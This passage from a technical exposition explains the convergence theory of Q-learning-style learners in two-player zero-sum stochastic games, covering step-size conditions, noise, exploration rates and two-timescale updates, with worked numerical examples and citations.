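Random disturbances of the payoffs add to ω, so they must be bounded too. Sayin and colleagues assume independent disturbances within a fixed range. Baudin and Laraki require only that mean-zero disturbances have bounded variance given the history. Payoff-based learners have a larger error, since some of their rules divide each correction by the probability of the action taken.

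### The other noise, in the beliefs

Player 1's beliefs about player 2 are noisy for a different reason, namely his random exploration. In the simulation by Sayin and colleagues, where ε is 0.02, the best-looking of his four actions comes up with probability 0.985 and each of the others with probability 0.005. Player 1 records a 1 for the action he took and a 0 for the rest. The difference between this record and its mean is the exploration noise,

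ν = eⱼ − E[eⱼ].

For the best-looking action, ν is 0.015 in 98.5 percent of stages and −0.985 in the rest, so its variance is only about 0.015. ν is also a martingale difference, because player 2's tables determine his best-looking action before he draws at random. The step size α scales ν in the belief-table update, while β scales ω in the Q-table update.

Averaging removes ν but not the shift caused by exploration. For the best-looking action, player 1's record fluctuates around a mean of 0.985, whereas the mean would be 1 for a player who never explored. This shift is the same at every visit, and its final effect depends on ε.

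A player who knows the model and never explores faces neither ω nor ν. For this player, Sayin and colleagues require that the step sizes α and β both go to zero, that each sums to infinity, and that β shrinks faster than α. For the model-free player, they also require that the squares of α and of β have finite sums.

### Following the noise through the updates

Each update mixes the old entry and the new target in the proportions 1−β and β. Because of this one can follow the accumulated noise on its own, in a sequence W that starts at 0:

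W ← (1−β) W + β ω.

Sayin and colleagues show that the error of every Q-entry lies within a band around W. They adapt a theorem from Tsitsiklis's *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), which proved convergence for rules that update different entries at different times. The band's width is deterministic and shrinks because of the Shapley operator. The remaining question is whether W goes to zero.

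Let V be the variance of W, and suppose for simplicity that ω has variance 13.44 at every visit. Then

V ← (1−β)² V + β² · 13.44.

The cross term between the old W and ω has mean zero, because the old W is determined by the past and ω has mean zero given the past.

With step size 1/n at the n-th visit, W is the plain average of the sampling errors so far and V is 13.44/n. After 100 visits the standard deviation is 0.37. With β fixed at 0.1, V levels off at 0.1 · 13.44 / 1.9 = 0.71, where each visit adds as much variance as it removes. The standard deviation gets close to 0.84 within about 20 visits and stays there.

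| Step size at visit n | Standard deviation of W after 100 visits | After 10,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 0.37 | 0.037 | 0.0037 |
| 1/n^(2/3) | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.026 |
| 1/√n | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

For every schedule except 1/n, V is roughly half the current step size times the variance of ω. Larger steps therefore leave more noise in the estimate, and that noise shrinks only as fast as the steps do.

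### The Robbins–Monro conditions

*A Stochastic Approximation Method* (Robbins and Monro, 1951) introduced this kind of procedure for a statistical problem. An experimenter picks a level x, sees a random response whose average rises with x, and wants the level at which the average response equals a given number. One application in the paper is finding the level at which a given share of subjects respond, when each trial shows only whether the subject responded. After each trial the experimenter moves x a little up or down depending on the response. A Q-entry fits this scheme when the next-state values are settled. The entry is the level, the entry minus the sampled target is the response, and the player wants the entry at which the average response is zero.

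Two conditions on the step sizes have become standard since then:

Σ βₙ = ∞ and Σ βₙ² < ∞.

The condition that the steps add up to infinity concerns the starting error. After n visits, the share of it still in the estimate is

(1−β₁)(1−β₂)···(1−βₙ),

which is at most e raised to minus the sum of the steps. If the sum grows without limit, this share goes to zero. If the sum is finite and no single step equals 1, some of the starting error stays for good. Take βₙ = 1/(n+1)². These steps add up to about 0.64, and the product above tends to exactly ½. A player who starts at 0 in the 70 percent example and should reach 1.6 would end up at 0.8 on average, however long she played.

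Littman's schedule in the soccer experiment would have run into this problem with more training. He stopped after a million moves, when the step size had reached 0.01. If he had continued with the same rate of decay, the remaining step sizes would have summed to only about 2,200. Spread evenly over the game's 19,000 entries (20·19 positions × 2 ball carriers × 25 joint actions), that is about 0.11 each, so almost 90 percent of any error left in an entry after the first million moves would have been permanent.

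The condition on the squares controls the noise. Robbins and Monro prove that the two conditions together are enough by tracking b, the expected squared distance between the estimate and the solution. For a single Q-entry with settled next-state values, their equation becomes

bₙ₊₁ = bₙ − 2βₙ bₙ + βₙ² cₙ,

where cₙ is the expected squared gap between entry and target. The middle term is the pull toward the solution. The last term is always positive, and it cannot exceed a constant times βₙ² because the observations are bounded. So if the squares have a finite sum, all the outward pushes together are finite. Now suppose b stayed above some positive level forever. The steps add up to infinity, so the total pull would be infinite, and b would eventually be negative, which is impossible. Hence b gets as close to zero as one likes. It can't climb back either, since the pushes still to come add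 up to less and less.

A constant step size of 0.1 violates the condition on squares. As the table shows, the entry then has the right expected value but keeps fluctuating around 1.6, with a typical error of 0.84.

Robbins and Monro assumed bounded observations, called their restrictions severe, and said they did not know whether bounded variance would be enough. In a discounted game with finitely many states and actions, their assumption is not restrictive because discounting keeps the observations bounded. Their conclusion is also weaker than that of the learning theorems. It shows that the probability of a large error at any given visit tends to zero as visits accumulate, but it does not rule out large errors recurring indefinitely. *Revisiting Stochastic Approximation and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Karandikar, Rao and Vidyasagar, 2025) credits Gladyshev with proving the stronger result,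 convergence with probability 1, in 1965. In Gladyshev's proof, the finite sum of squared step sizes keeps the estimates bounded, and the infinite sum of step sizes then ensures that they converge to the solution.

### Which of the conditions are necessary

The step sizes 1/√n violate the condition on squares, because their squares are 1/n, which sum to infinity. The table shows that the noise still goes to zero with these step sizes, though slowly, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

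Benaïm (1999), in *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms*, gives a weaker one for bounded noise. It is enough that

Σ exp(−c/βₙ) < ∞ for every c > 0.

The steps n^(−ρ) satisfy this for every positive ρ, because a weighted sum of many bounded, mean-zero errors is very unlikely to be many standard deviations from zero. With steps 1/√n in the 70 percent example, the chance that W exceeds 0.5 in size at the millionth visit is below one in three million, by the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. These chances have a finite sum over all visits, so W exceeds 0.5 in size only finitely often. The same holds for any other threshold. For steps that shrink like 1/log n, the typical size of W still goes to zero, but the chances no longer have a finite sum for small thresholds, so this argument does not guarantee that large errors ever stop.

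Karandikar and colleagues point out that the steps must still go to zero and add up to infinity when the noise is independent with a fixed distribution and finite variance. They also show that stricter conditions on the steps allow looser conditions on the noise, and vice versa. With steps 1/n, for example, martingale-difference noise need not have finite variance; a bound on a moment of order slightly above one is enough.

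*Revisiting Step-Size Assumptions in Stochastic Approximation* (Lauand and Meyn, 2024) proves convergence with probability 1 for steps n^(−ρ) with any ρ strictly between 0 and 1. Lauand and Meyn write that they know of no earlier proof for ρ up to ½, even for martingale-difference noise, although Benaïm's condition already covers that range when the noise and the estimates are bounded. Their theorem does not need bounded noise.

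Many researchers still assume the classical range. *Weak Convergence Rates for Partial-Sum Processes of Nonlinear Stochastic Approximation* (2026) takes exponents strictly between ½ and 1, though it allows noise whose distribution depends on the past and changes over time. Sayin and colleagues' example has exponents above ½ for both α and β, with the larger one for β, and their simulation uses 0.51 and 1. Since ω and ν are both bounded, their theorem probably doesn't require the squared step sizes to have finite sums. Confirming this would mean checking the rest of the proof, because it also compares the two step sizes.

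### Why anyone would want larger steps

If noise were the only source of error, 1/n would be the best schedule in the table. But the targets also move during learning, and small steps follow them poorly. For example, the state Won pays 1 at every stage, with no randomness, and is worth 4 at γ = 3/4. A player who starts with the estimate Q̂ = 0 computes the target 1 + ¾·Q̂, which depends on the estimate she is correcting. Each update therefore reduces the error by only a fraction β/4. To reduce the error from 4 to 0.4, she needs about 4,400 visits with steps 1/n and 53 with steps 1/n^(2/3).

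The gap widens as γ approaches 1. For γ = 0.99, with steps 1/n, reducing the error tenfold would take about 10^100 visits. The sum of the steps is infinite, as the theory requires, but it grows only like the logarithm of n, and discounting slows the correction by another factor of 100. Lauand and Meyn note that 1/n, the choice in the original formulation of Q-learning, converges poorly unless it is multiplied by a large enough constant.

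Averaging the estimates gives both fast correction and low noise. The learner takes steps larger than 1/n and reports the average of her estimates from after an initial period, instead of the latest one. This is called Polyak-Ruppert averaging. Lauand and Meyn show that for martingale-difference noise and steps 1/n^a, the squared error of the average falls like 1/n for any a between 0 and 1. In the 70 percent example, with steps 1/n^(2/3), the latest estimate after 10,000 visits has a standard deviation of 0.12, while the average's is about 0.037, as with steps 1/n.

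*Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Doan, 2024) studies two coupled estimates that change at different speeds, for which step sizes of 1/k^(2/3) and 1/k are typical. It averages the noisy corrections before applying them, using the same recursion as for W. This improves the proven rate for the squared error from 1/k^(2/3) to 1/k. The proof requires a strong form of monotonicity, roughly that each correction always points toward the solution with at least a minimum strength, and Doan notes that it does not immediately apply to zero-sum Markov games.

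### Noise that remembers the state

The analysis so far assumed that the sampling error is drawn afresh at each step. In many learning rules, the noise is instead correlated over time, because the state of the game tends to persist from one stage to the next.

Suppose a learner keeps one number for the whole game, her average payoff per stage. There are two states, with payoffs 1 and −1, and at each stage the game stays in its current state with probability 0.9. The true average is 0, but after a payoff of 1 the expected next payoff is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the errors are not martingale differences. They still average out, but she needs nine times as many observations as she would with independent payoffs for the same accuracy.

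The usual way to handle such noise, which Lauand and Meyn attribute to Métivier and Priouret, is to rewrite it as a martingale difference plus terms that nearly cancel. Here, if Φₙ is the payoff at stage n and mₙ₊₁ = Φₙ₊₁ − 0.8 Φₙ is the unpredictable part of the next one, then

Φₙ = 5 mₙ₊₁ − 5 (Φₙ₊₁ − Φₙ).

The first term is a martingale difference with variance 9, which explains the factor of nine. When summed over many stages, the terms in the second bracket cancel except for the first and last.

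A worse problem appears when the noise multiplies the estimate. Consider the rule

x ← x + β · ( Φ − (1 + Φ/2) x ),

with the same payoffs Φ. For a fixed x the average correction is −x, so the solution is 0. But during a run of payoffs of 1, x rises, and at just those times the factor in front of x is 1.5 and pulls it down harder. During a run of −1, x falls and the factor is only 0.5. The upward errors shrink more than the downward ones, and x settles at about −2β on average. If Φ were independent from stage to stage, this would not happen, because x would carry no information about the next Φ.

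Lauand and Meyn find the same pattern in general. Noise that has memory and multiplies the estimate can leave a bias proportional to the step size, and averaging the estimates does not remove it. With steps n^(−ρ) and ρ below ½, this bias shrinks to zero more slowly than the random error, so it dominates. They therefore recommend a small ρ only where the noise is a martingale difference or does not depend on the estimate.

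Tabular Q-learning has martingale-difference noise, while temporal-difference learning with linear function approximation, where states share parameters, has a harder kind of noise. A player who replaces her Q-table with a shared-parameter function, as one must in a very large game, may therefore no longer have martingale-difference noise.

### What the counters do

A model-free player's Q-table avoids most of this because each entry has its own counter. The entry for (s,a) is updated only at visits to that pair. However long the game goes between visits, and however persistent its states are in that time, the next state at each visit is a new draw from p(·|s,a). The entry's sampling errors therefore form a martingale difference sequence.

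The entry's step size at each stage of the game is random. It is β at the current count if the pair has just occurred and zero otherwise. The player knows it before the game draws the next state, so the argument that the sampling error has mean zero still holds. Karandikar and colleagues mention that random step sizes arise when a rule updates only some entries at a time, and that a method by Robbins and Siegmund can deal with them. If the pair occurs infinitely often, the entry's step sizes over all stages have the same sum as β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, and the same is true of their squares.

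Setting step sizes by a common clock, the stage number, does worse than counting each pair's own visits. Suppose a pair comes up in 1 percent of stages and the player uses step size 1/k at stage k. After a million stages, about 87 percent of the entry's starting error remains on average. If she instead uses 1/(n+1) at the pair's n-th visit, only about one ten-thousandth remains. If the visits fell only at stages 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the steps under the common clock would have a finite sum, and the entry would stop changing long before it reached its target. Baudin and Laraki can use a common clock for their state values because they update every state at every stage. They use counters for the action frequencies because they update those only in the current state.

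Counters do not make the entries fully independent, because the target for one pair contains the values of other states, and the counters of different pairs advance at different rates. Counters also do not affect how often a pair occurs. If the players stop visiting a pair, its entry keeps its last error under any step-size schedule, and a model-free player can prevent this only by exploring.

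## How often random exploration tries each pair of actions

A player who only plays best responses by her current estimates gets no evidence about the actions she underrates. Suppose the players in the example keep restarting from Open, with q = 1. Player 1 has the correct entries for Bottom, 4 and 0, but starts with −1 for both Top entries, whose correct values are 2 and 4. Whatever she believes about player 2, she expects at least 0 from Bottom and −1 from Top, so she always plays Bottom and never corrects the Top entries. Player 2, if his own table is right, learns to expect Bottom, answers with Right, and sends the game to Lost every time. Player 1 therefore earns 0 forever in a state where she could secure 8/3.

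A player who knows the model avoids this trap because she recalculates all four entries at each visit. The trap is well known for a single model-free player. In *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) note that a Q-learner who always takes the best-looking action does not find the optimum in general. They also list greedy learners that did very well in practice, including the strongest backgammon program of the time, so greedy learners do not always fall into the trap.

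### The exploration rule and its floor

Sayin and colleagues let a model-free player take her best response with probability 1−ε and draw an action uniformly at random with probability ε. The random draw can also pick the best response, so with m actions the best response has probability 1−ε+ε/m and every other action has probability ε/m.

The two players move simultaneously and make their random draws independently. Given the history, the chance of a joint action is the product of two such probabilities, and neither factor can be smaller than ε divided by the number of that player's actions. If the players have |A¹| and |A²| actions, then at every visit to a state, whatever the tables contain,

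P(joint action a | history) ≥ ε² / (|A¹||A²|).

For the game that Sayin and colleagues simulate, with ε = 0.02 and four actions each, the 16 joint actions fall into three groups:

| Joint action | Number of pairs | Chance of each pair per visit | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both actions are best responses | 1 | 0.985² = 0.97 | almost always |
| One is a best response, the other is not | 6 | 0.985 · 0.005 = 0.0049 | once in about 200 visits |
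| Neither is a best response | 9 | 0.005² = 0.000025 | once in 40,000 visits |

If the best responses stay the same throughout, the players need about 113,000 visits to the state on average to see each of the nine rare pairs at least once. With three equally frequent states, they need about 470,000 stages on average to see all 27 rare pairs.

A single learner with four actions and the same ε would try each action at least once in 200 visits on average. The frequency of a rare pair is the square of that rate because both players must explore on the same visit. Raising ε to 0.2 makes the rare pairs a hundred times as frequent, once in 400 visits. But at least one player then deviates from the best response in 28 percent of visits instead of 3 percent, and the equilibrium error that remains because of exploration grows in proportion to ε.

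Errors in the entries for the rarest pairs also matter least. When player 1 adds up a row, she weights each column by her belief that player 2 will play it, which settles near 0.005 for a column he plays only at random. If payoffs are between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.8, entries lie between −5 and 5, so even the worst possible error in one such entry shifts the row total by only 0.05. If that column later becomes player 2's best response, its weight rises, but the pair then comes up once in 200 visits.

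The convergence proof by Sayin and colleagues requires each pair's count to keep up with the state's count, so that after c visits to the state the pair has come up at least mc times, for some fixed positive fraction m. They show that the chance of falling short shrinks geometrically in c if m is small enough. With a floor of 1 in 40,000 on the pair's probability at each visit, their bound works for m up to about 1.75 per million, while the pair should come up at least 25 times per million visits on average. The gap comes from a crude estimate, which is good enough for the proof because any positive m will do. A standard Chernoff bound is much tighter. It shows that after ten million visits, the chance that the pair has come up less than half as often as the floor predicts is below one in ten trillion.

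### Letting exploration fade

With a fixed ε, both players keep making random moves, so they reach only an approximate equilibrium. Sayin and colleagues remark that the players can reach an exact equilibrium in the limit if they reduce ε at a suitable rate. They do not work out the rate for their rule, but a short calculation gives an upper bound on how fast ε can decrease.

Suppose both players explore with probability ε_c at the c-th visit to a state. They can follow this schedule without communicating, because both see the state and so have the same count. Suppose also that, from some visit on, neither action in a pair is a best response, for example because each is worse than another action whatever the opponent does. From then on, the players choose that pair at visit c with probability exactly ε_c²/(|A¹||A²|).

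The textbook Borel–Cantelli lemma can be used to show that infinitely many events happen only if the events are independent. Visits to a state are not independent, so Singh and colleagues use a conditional version. Let p_c be the probability of the c-th event given everything before it. Then, with probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen if and only if the p_c add up to infinity.

So the pair keeps coming up forever only if

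Σ ε_c² = ∞.

For ε_c = c^(−κ), the sum of ε_c² = c^(−2κ) is infinite only when κ ≤ ½. This condition is also enough for every other joint action, because each has probability at least ε_c²/(|A¹||A²|).

Below the limit, the expected number of occurrences after c visits is about

c^(1−2κ) / ((1−2κ)|A¹||A²|).

The actual number stays close to this. Freedman (1973), in *Another Note on the Borel-Cantelli Lemma and the Strong Law*, showed that a large gap between the count and the sum of the conditional probabilities is exponentially unlikely. Hill (1983), in *A Stronger Form of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma*, proved that if this sum s grows without limit, the gap divided by √s·log s goes to zero. Here are the expected counts for one rare pair with four actions per player:

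| Exploration rate at visit c | After 10,000 visits | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, fixed | 0.25 | 25 | 25,000 |
| c^(−1/4) | 12 | 125 | 3,950 |
| c^(−2/5) | 1.7 | 4.7 | 19 |
| c^(−1/2) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1/c | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At κ = ½ the pair recurs forever, but the number of visits must grow about nine-millionfold for each additional expected occurrence. With an exploration rate of 1/c, there is a 90 percent chance that the pair never occurs.

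The rate 1/c is a useful comparison because it is safe for one player. Singh and colleagues call an exploration rule "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE) if the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state she visits infinitely often, and in the limit takes the best-looking action with probability 1. They prove that exploring with probability b/c at the c-th visit satisfies both conditions for any constant b between 0 and 1, because the numbers 1/c add up to infinity. The squares of these numbers have a finite sum, so two players who each follow this rule try each of the rare pairs only finitely often, even though they keep trying all their own actions forever.

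The players can explore at different rates. If player 1 explores at rate c^(−κ₁) and player 2 at rate c^(−κ₂), the chance of a rare pair falls like c^(−(κ₁+κ₂)), so the condition is κ₁ + κ₂ ≤ 1. One player can therefore reduce her exploration as fast as the one-player theory allows only if the other keeps his constant.

The players can still reach an equilibrium if they stop trying the rare pairs. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone, and a change by one player never produces a pair in which both actions are out of use, so wrong Q-entries for those pairs do not affect whether the strategies are in equilibrium. But Sayin and colleagues also prove that every Q-entry converges to within a bounded error, and in their proof they show that the two players' Q-tables nearly sum to zero in every entry. Both results can fail for pairs the players no longer try.

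Singh and colleagues point out another drawback of fading exploration, which is that the learner adapts more and more slowly if the environment changes. A learner who keeps exploring can stay adaptive, but her actions never become optimal. They add that persistent exploration is partly self-defeating if step sizes go to zero, because the learner keeps making discoveries but can no longer learn from them.

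### Softmax exploration

The ε rule treats all inferior actions alike, and it changes abruptly when two actions swap places. Softmax exploration is a smooth alternative. If q(i) is the estimated value of action i, a player chooses i with probability

exp(q(i)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q(b)/τ),

where τ is a positive number called the temperature. At a high temperature all actions are almost equally likely, and as τ goes to zero the player almost always takes the best one.

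In the first round of Open, player 1 valued Top at 2.8 and Bottom at 1.6. She would play Bottom with probability 0.01 under either ε = 0.02 or softmax with a temperature of about 0.26. If the gap between the estimates narrows from 1.2 to 0.1, the softmax player chooses Bottom about 40 percent of the time, while the ε player still chooses it with probability 0.01. If the gap widens to 4, the softmax player tries Bottom only once in about five million visits. Softmax explores most when the estimates are close, where a small error could change the choice. It rarely tries actions that look bad, which is a drawback when an action looks bad only because its estimate is wrong.

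The temperature sets the floor. If the estimates of any two actions differ by at most G, every one of m actions has probability at least

exp(−G/τ)/m.

Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, use softmax for payoff-based learners. They bound G by 2D, where D is the largest absolute payoff divided by 1−γ. For payoffs of at most 1, γ = 0.8 and four actions, G is at most 10, and the floor per player is about 1 in 90,000 at τ = 1 and about 1 in 2 billion at τ = ½. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) also notes the limited exploration of softmax policies.

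The floor shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, so a player has to lower the temperature very slowly. With τ_c = G/(κ ln c), the factor exp(−G/τ_c) equals c^(−κ), so the earlier calculation applies. For one player, Singh and colleagues prove that a temperature of C/ln c is GLIE, where C is the largest current gap between the best action and any other. This corresponds to κ = 1. Two players who want every pair to recur need κ ≤ ½, so their temperature has to be at least twice as high at every visit as in the one-player schedule.

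The schedule that Sayin, Zhang and colleagues propose stays within this limit. For large c, their temperature is close to 4D/(ρ·ρ_α·ln c), where ρ_α is the exponent of the faster step size and ρ is a constant that they require to be less than 2 − 1/ρ_α. With G = 2D, this gives κ = ρ·ρ_α/2, which is always below ½ and is 0.315 in their simulation. They bound ρ for a different reason, which is to limit the noise added by dividing corrections by action probabilities.

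The guaranteed minimum probability can be extremely low in practice. That simulation has γ = 0.6, three actions per player and a starting temperature of 0.07, so the formula guarantees each action a probability of at least only about 3 in 10³² at the first visit. The value estimates still approached the equilibrium values, presumably because the actual gaps between actions were far smaller than in the worst case.

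### Reaching every state

All these frequencies are per visit to a state. If the game stops returning to a state, exploring in other states does not improve the players' estimates for that state. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues give the example of an absorbing state, which the game never leaves once it enters. The players can then no longer improve their estimates for any other state.

Open is a game of this kind if the players do not restart it. With q = 1, any joint action except Top and Left takes the game out of Open for good, so the players can correct at most one of the other three entries, and only once. More exploration makes this worse because the game tends to leave Open sooner. With ε = 0.02, the game stays in Open with probability at most 0.99² at each step, so the expected number of visits is at most about 50. With ε = 0.2, this bound is about 5.

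Convergence theorems therefore include an assumption about which states the game reaches. There are four common versions, from weakest to strongest.

| Assumption | Where it appears | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The game visits every state infinitely often, with probability 1 | Sayin and colleagues | any game in which play happens to meet the condition |
| Some sequence of joint actions leads from any state to any other | Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, for a temperature that stays above zero | states that the players reach only by experimenting |
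| Every sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other within a fixed number of stages | Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, for a temperature that goes to zero | zero probabilities for some direct moves |
| Every transition probability is positive | Donmez and colleagues | direct moves between all states, whatever the players do |

The first assumption is about how play turns out, so one can't check it from the rules of the game alone. With a fixed ε, it is equivalent to the second. The second is necessary because if no joint actions lead from s to s', the game cannot return to s' after visiting s. To see that it is also sufficient, suppose some sequence of n joint actions leads from s to s' with positive probability. The players choose each joint action in it with at least the floor probability, so they complete the sequence with some fixed positive probability. They keep getting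 new chances to do this, so by the conditional Borel–Cantelli lemma the game reaches s' infinitely often.

The equivalence fails for players who never explore. Consider a game with two states, Home and Away, and two actions per player, A and B. The game moves from Home to Away only if both players choose B, and it always returns from Away to Home. If A is the best response for both players in Home, players who know the model and never explore never reach Away, while players with ε = 0.02 reach it on average once per 10,000 visits to Home.

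Now suppose the players reduce their exploration in Home as c^(−κ). The second assumption is still enough for infinitely many visits to every state, as long as κ is at most ½ and each state has its own counter. This follows from extending Singh and colleagues' single-player argument to joint actions. If the game visited only some of the states infinitely often, one of those states would have a joint action that can lead outside the group. The players would take that action infinitely often, so the game would leave the group infinitely often, which is a contradiction.

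But the visits can become very unequal. With κ = ¼, play moves to Away about 500 times in the first million visits to Home and about 5,000 times in the first hundred million, so Away's share falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 and keeps falling. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues therefore switch to the third assumption when the temperature goes to zero, because it ensures that the game visits all states at comparable frequencies however the players behave. The game with Home and Away does not satisfy this assumption, because the players can choose A forever.

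*Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2023) bounds how long play takes to visit every state. Suppose the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L stages, whatever the players do. Then the chance that a trip takes more than 2L stages is at most ½, so the chance of missing a given state in k successive blocks of 2L stages is at most 2^(−k). Any 2L·log₂(|S|/δ) consecutive stages therefore include a visit to every state with probability at least 1−δ. For three states, L = 10 and δ = 0.001, this is about 231 stages.

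When both players use fixed stationary strategies, the state follows a Markov chain, and two papers with finite-time bounds state the assumption in terms of this chain. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) requires only that at least one pair of strategies gives an irreducible and aperiodic chain. A chain is irreducible if it can get from any state to any other, and aperiodic if its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed number of stages greater than one. *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* requires every pair of deterministic stationary strategies to give such a chain, which is close to the third assumption in the table.

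Aperiodicity is an extra requirement. If three states form a ring and every move leads to the next state whatever the players do, the game visits each state exactly once every three stages. This is ideal for learning, and it satisfies the third assumption in the table. But the chain is periodic under every pair of strategies, so neither paper's condition covers this game. The game also fails the fourth assumption, because it can never skip a state.

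Donmez and colleagues use the fourth assumption, though they acknowledge that weaker ones would be enough for zero-sum games. Their paper also covers games with identical interests, which would be harder to analyze under weaker assumptions.

Sayin and colleagues suggest future work that drops the visiting condition. The players could then hold wrong estimates for states they no longer reach, and the goal would be a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs only have to match the play she observes. In the version of Open without restarts, the players could reach Won or Lost with badly wrong estimates for Open and never observe anything afterwards that contradicts them.

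## Why value estimates must change more slowly than strategy estimates

A model-free player's beliefs affect her value estimates, which affect the stage games and her best responses in other states. Player 2 reacts to what she plays, which changes her beliefs again.

This feedback is strong in the state Open. Take q = 1, and suppose player 1 has the other three entries right and always closes the whole gap for Top and Left, so that this entry equals ¾ of her current estimate of Open. If she believes that player 2 plays Left two thirds of the time, she values Open at 8/3 and the entry is 2, which is correct. If her belief in Left rises to 90 percent, she values Open at 3.6 and the entry rises to 2.7. If it falls to 30 percent, the entry also rises to about 2.7. In equilibrium, player 1 plays Top 67 percent of the time when the entry is 2 and about 75 percent when it is 2.7. So the equilibrium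 the players are looking for moves whenever their beliefs do, and the tracking error remains until the beliefs catch up.

Sayin and colleagues mention an older rule of this kind, Tesauro's Hyper-Q from 2003. It resembles their own but updates everything at one speed and has no convergence guarantee for any class of stochastic games.

### Two speeds

Sayin and colleagues let the Q-table change more slowly than the beliefs. For a player who knows the model, they require that

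β_c / α_c → 0,

where c is the number of visits to the state. This is two-timescale learning. Perkins and Leslie (2011), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation with Differential Inclusions*, credit the idea to Borkar and describe its effect: the faster estimate has always adjusted fully to the current value of the slower one. Donmez and colleagues use three speeds for learners who cannot see the opponent's actions.

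The simulation by Sayin and colleagues uses step sizes α_c = (c+1)^(−0.51) for beliefs and β_c = 1/(c+1) for Q-values. After 10,000 visits to a state, α is about 1/110, so a belief mostly reflects the last 110 visits or so. Over those visits, a player who knows the model moves a Q-entry only about 1 percent of the way to its target, so the stage game hardly changes while the belief forms.

Over the first 10,000 visits, the belief step sizes α add up to about 185 and the value step sizes β to just under 10. After a million visits, the sums are about 1,780 and 14. Both sums grow without limit, so both tables can keep changing, but the beliefs can change far more than the values.

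Sayin and colleagues note that researchers in evolutionary game theory similarly assume that people change their choices faster than their preferences. Here, the Q-table corresponds to the preferences.

For the proof, they write the Q-update as if it ran at the speed of the beliefs:

Q̂(s,a) ← Q̂(s,a) + α · E(s,a), with E(s,a) = (β/α) · [target − Q̂(s,a)].

The bracket is at most 2D in absolute value, where D is the largest absolute payoff divided by 1−γ, so E goes to zero if β/α does. On the beliefs' timescale, the Q-table is then constant up to an error that goes to zero. The other states affect this state only through E, so one can study the beliefs in each state separately.

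### Counters that fall behind

Without a model, this argument has a gap because the two tables use different counters. A player updates her belief at every visit to s, with step size α_c, where c is the number of visits to s. She updates the entry for (s,a) only when the players choose a in s, with step size β_n, where n is the number of times they have done so and may be much smaller than c. The ratio in E is then β_n/α_c, and Ozdaglar and colleagues note that this can undermine the separation of speeds.

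The table shows how large the effect is for the step sizes above, with ε = 0.02 and four actions per player.

| How often the entry changes | Updates in 1 million visits | β_n/α_c after 1 million visits | Visits until β_n/α_c is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every visit (known model) | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 110 |
| Once in 200 visits (one player explores) | 5,000 | 0.23 | 5.5 million |
| Once in 40,000 visits (both explore) | 25 | 44 | 270 billion |

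So after a million visits, the step size for the value estimate of one of the rarest pairs is 44 times the step size for a belief, even though the value estimate should change more slowly.

To rule this out in the long run, Sayin and colleagues add a stronger condition. The step size β must be decreasing, and for every m between 0 and 1 (including 1),

β_⌊mc⌋ / α_c → 0,

where ⌊mc⌋ is mc rounded down. The case m = 1 is the plain condition. The others cover an entry whose counter has reached only the fraction m of the state's counter. Small values of m are the hard cases, since a smaller count means a larger β.

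Perkins and Leslie use a similar pair of conditions, requiring that β_c/α_c → 0 and that β_⌊mc⌋ is never more than a fixed multiple of β_c. Multiplying the two gives the condition of Sayin and colleagues, which is therefore weaker. *A Note on Stability in Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation without Communication Delays* (2023) traces the bounded-multiple condition to Borkar as well. This condition is meant to make a rule that updates entries at different times behave, on average, like one that updates them all together. A single Q-learner with discounted payoffs converges without any such condition, even if her entries move at very different speeds, because the Bellman operator, the one-player version of the Shapley operator, shrinks the largest error whatever the order of updates. A player in a stochastic game needs the condition because it matters how fast her Q-table changes relative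 to her beliefs.

Step sizes of the form α_c = (c+1)^(−ρ_α) and β_c = (c+1)^(−ρ_β) satisfy everything if

½ < ρ_α < ρ_β ≤ 1.

For large c, the ratio is about

β_⌊mc⌋ / α_c ≈ m^(−ρ_β) · c^(ρ_α−ρ_β),

so m only contributes a constant factor, and the power of c takes the ratio to zero. The lower limit of ½ comes from the Robbins–Monro condition on squares, and the upper limit of 1 keeps the sum of the β's infinite. The exponents 0.51 and 1 are almost as far apart as these limits allow. A smaller ρ_β would correct the values faster, which matters when γ is close to 1, but it would reduce the separation. With ρ_β = 0.75, even a player who knows the model would need about 15,000 visits instead of 110 to get the ratio below 0.1.

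### Why the condition is enough

A pair's count n is random, so the condition on step sizes has to be combined with a bound on how far n can fall behind c. Sayin and colleagues do this in a lemma proving that E goes to zero with probability 1, even without a model.

For any small threshold τ, any m, and all large enough c, the condition implies that β_n/α_c can exceed τ only if n < mc. So it is enough to show that, for some m, n < mc happens only finitely often.

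Let p = ε²/(|A¹||A²|) be the smallest probability that exploration gives any joint action at a visit. A visit to the state is a hit if the players choose the joint action a, and a miss otherwise. Whatever happened at earlier visits, a hit has probability at least p, so a miss has probability at most 1−p. A hit also has probability at most 1−p, because some other joint action has probability at least p. Any particular sequence of hits and misses over the first c visits therefore has probability at most (1−p)^c.

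The number of lists with at most mc hits is at most 2^(H(m)c) for m below ½, where

H(m) = −m log₂ m − (1−m) log₂(1−m)

is the binary entropy of m. Hence

P(n ≤ mc) ≤ [ (1−p) · 2^H(m) ]^c.

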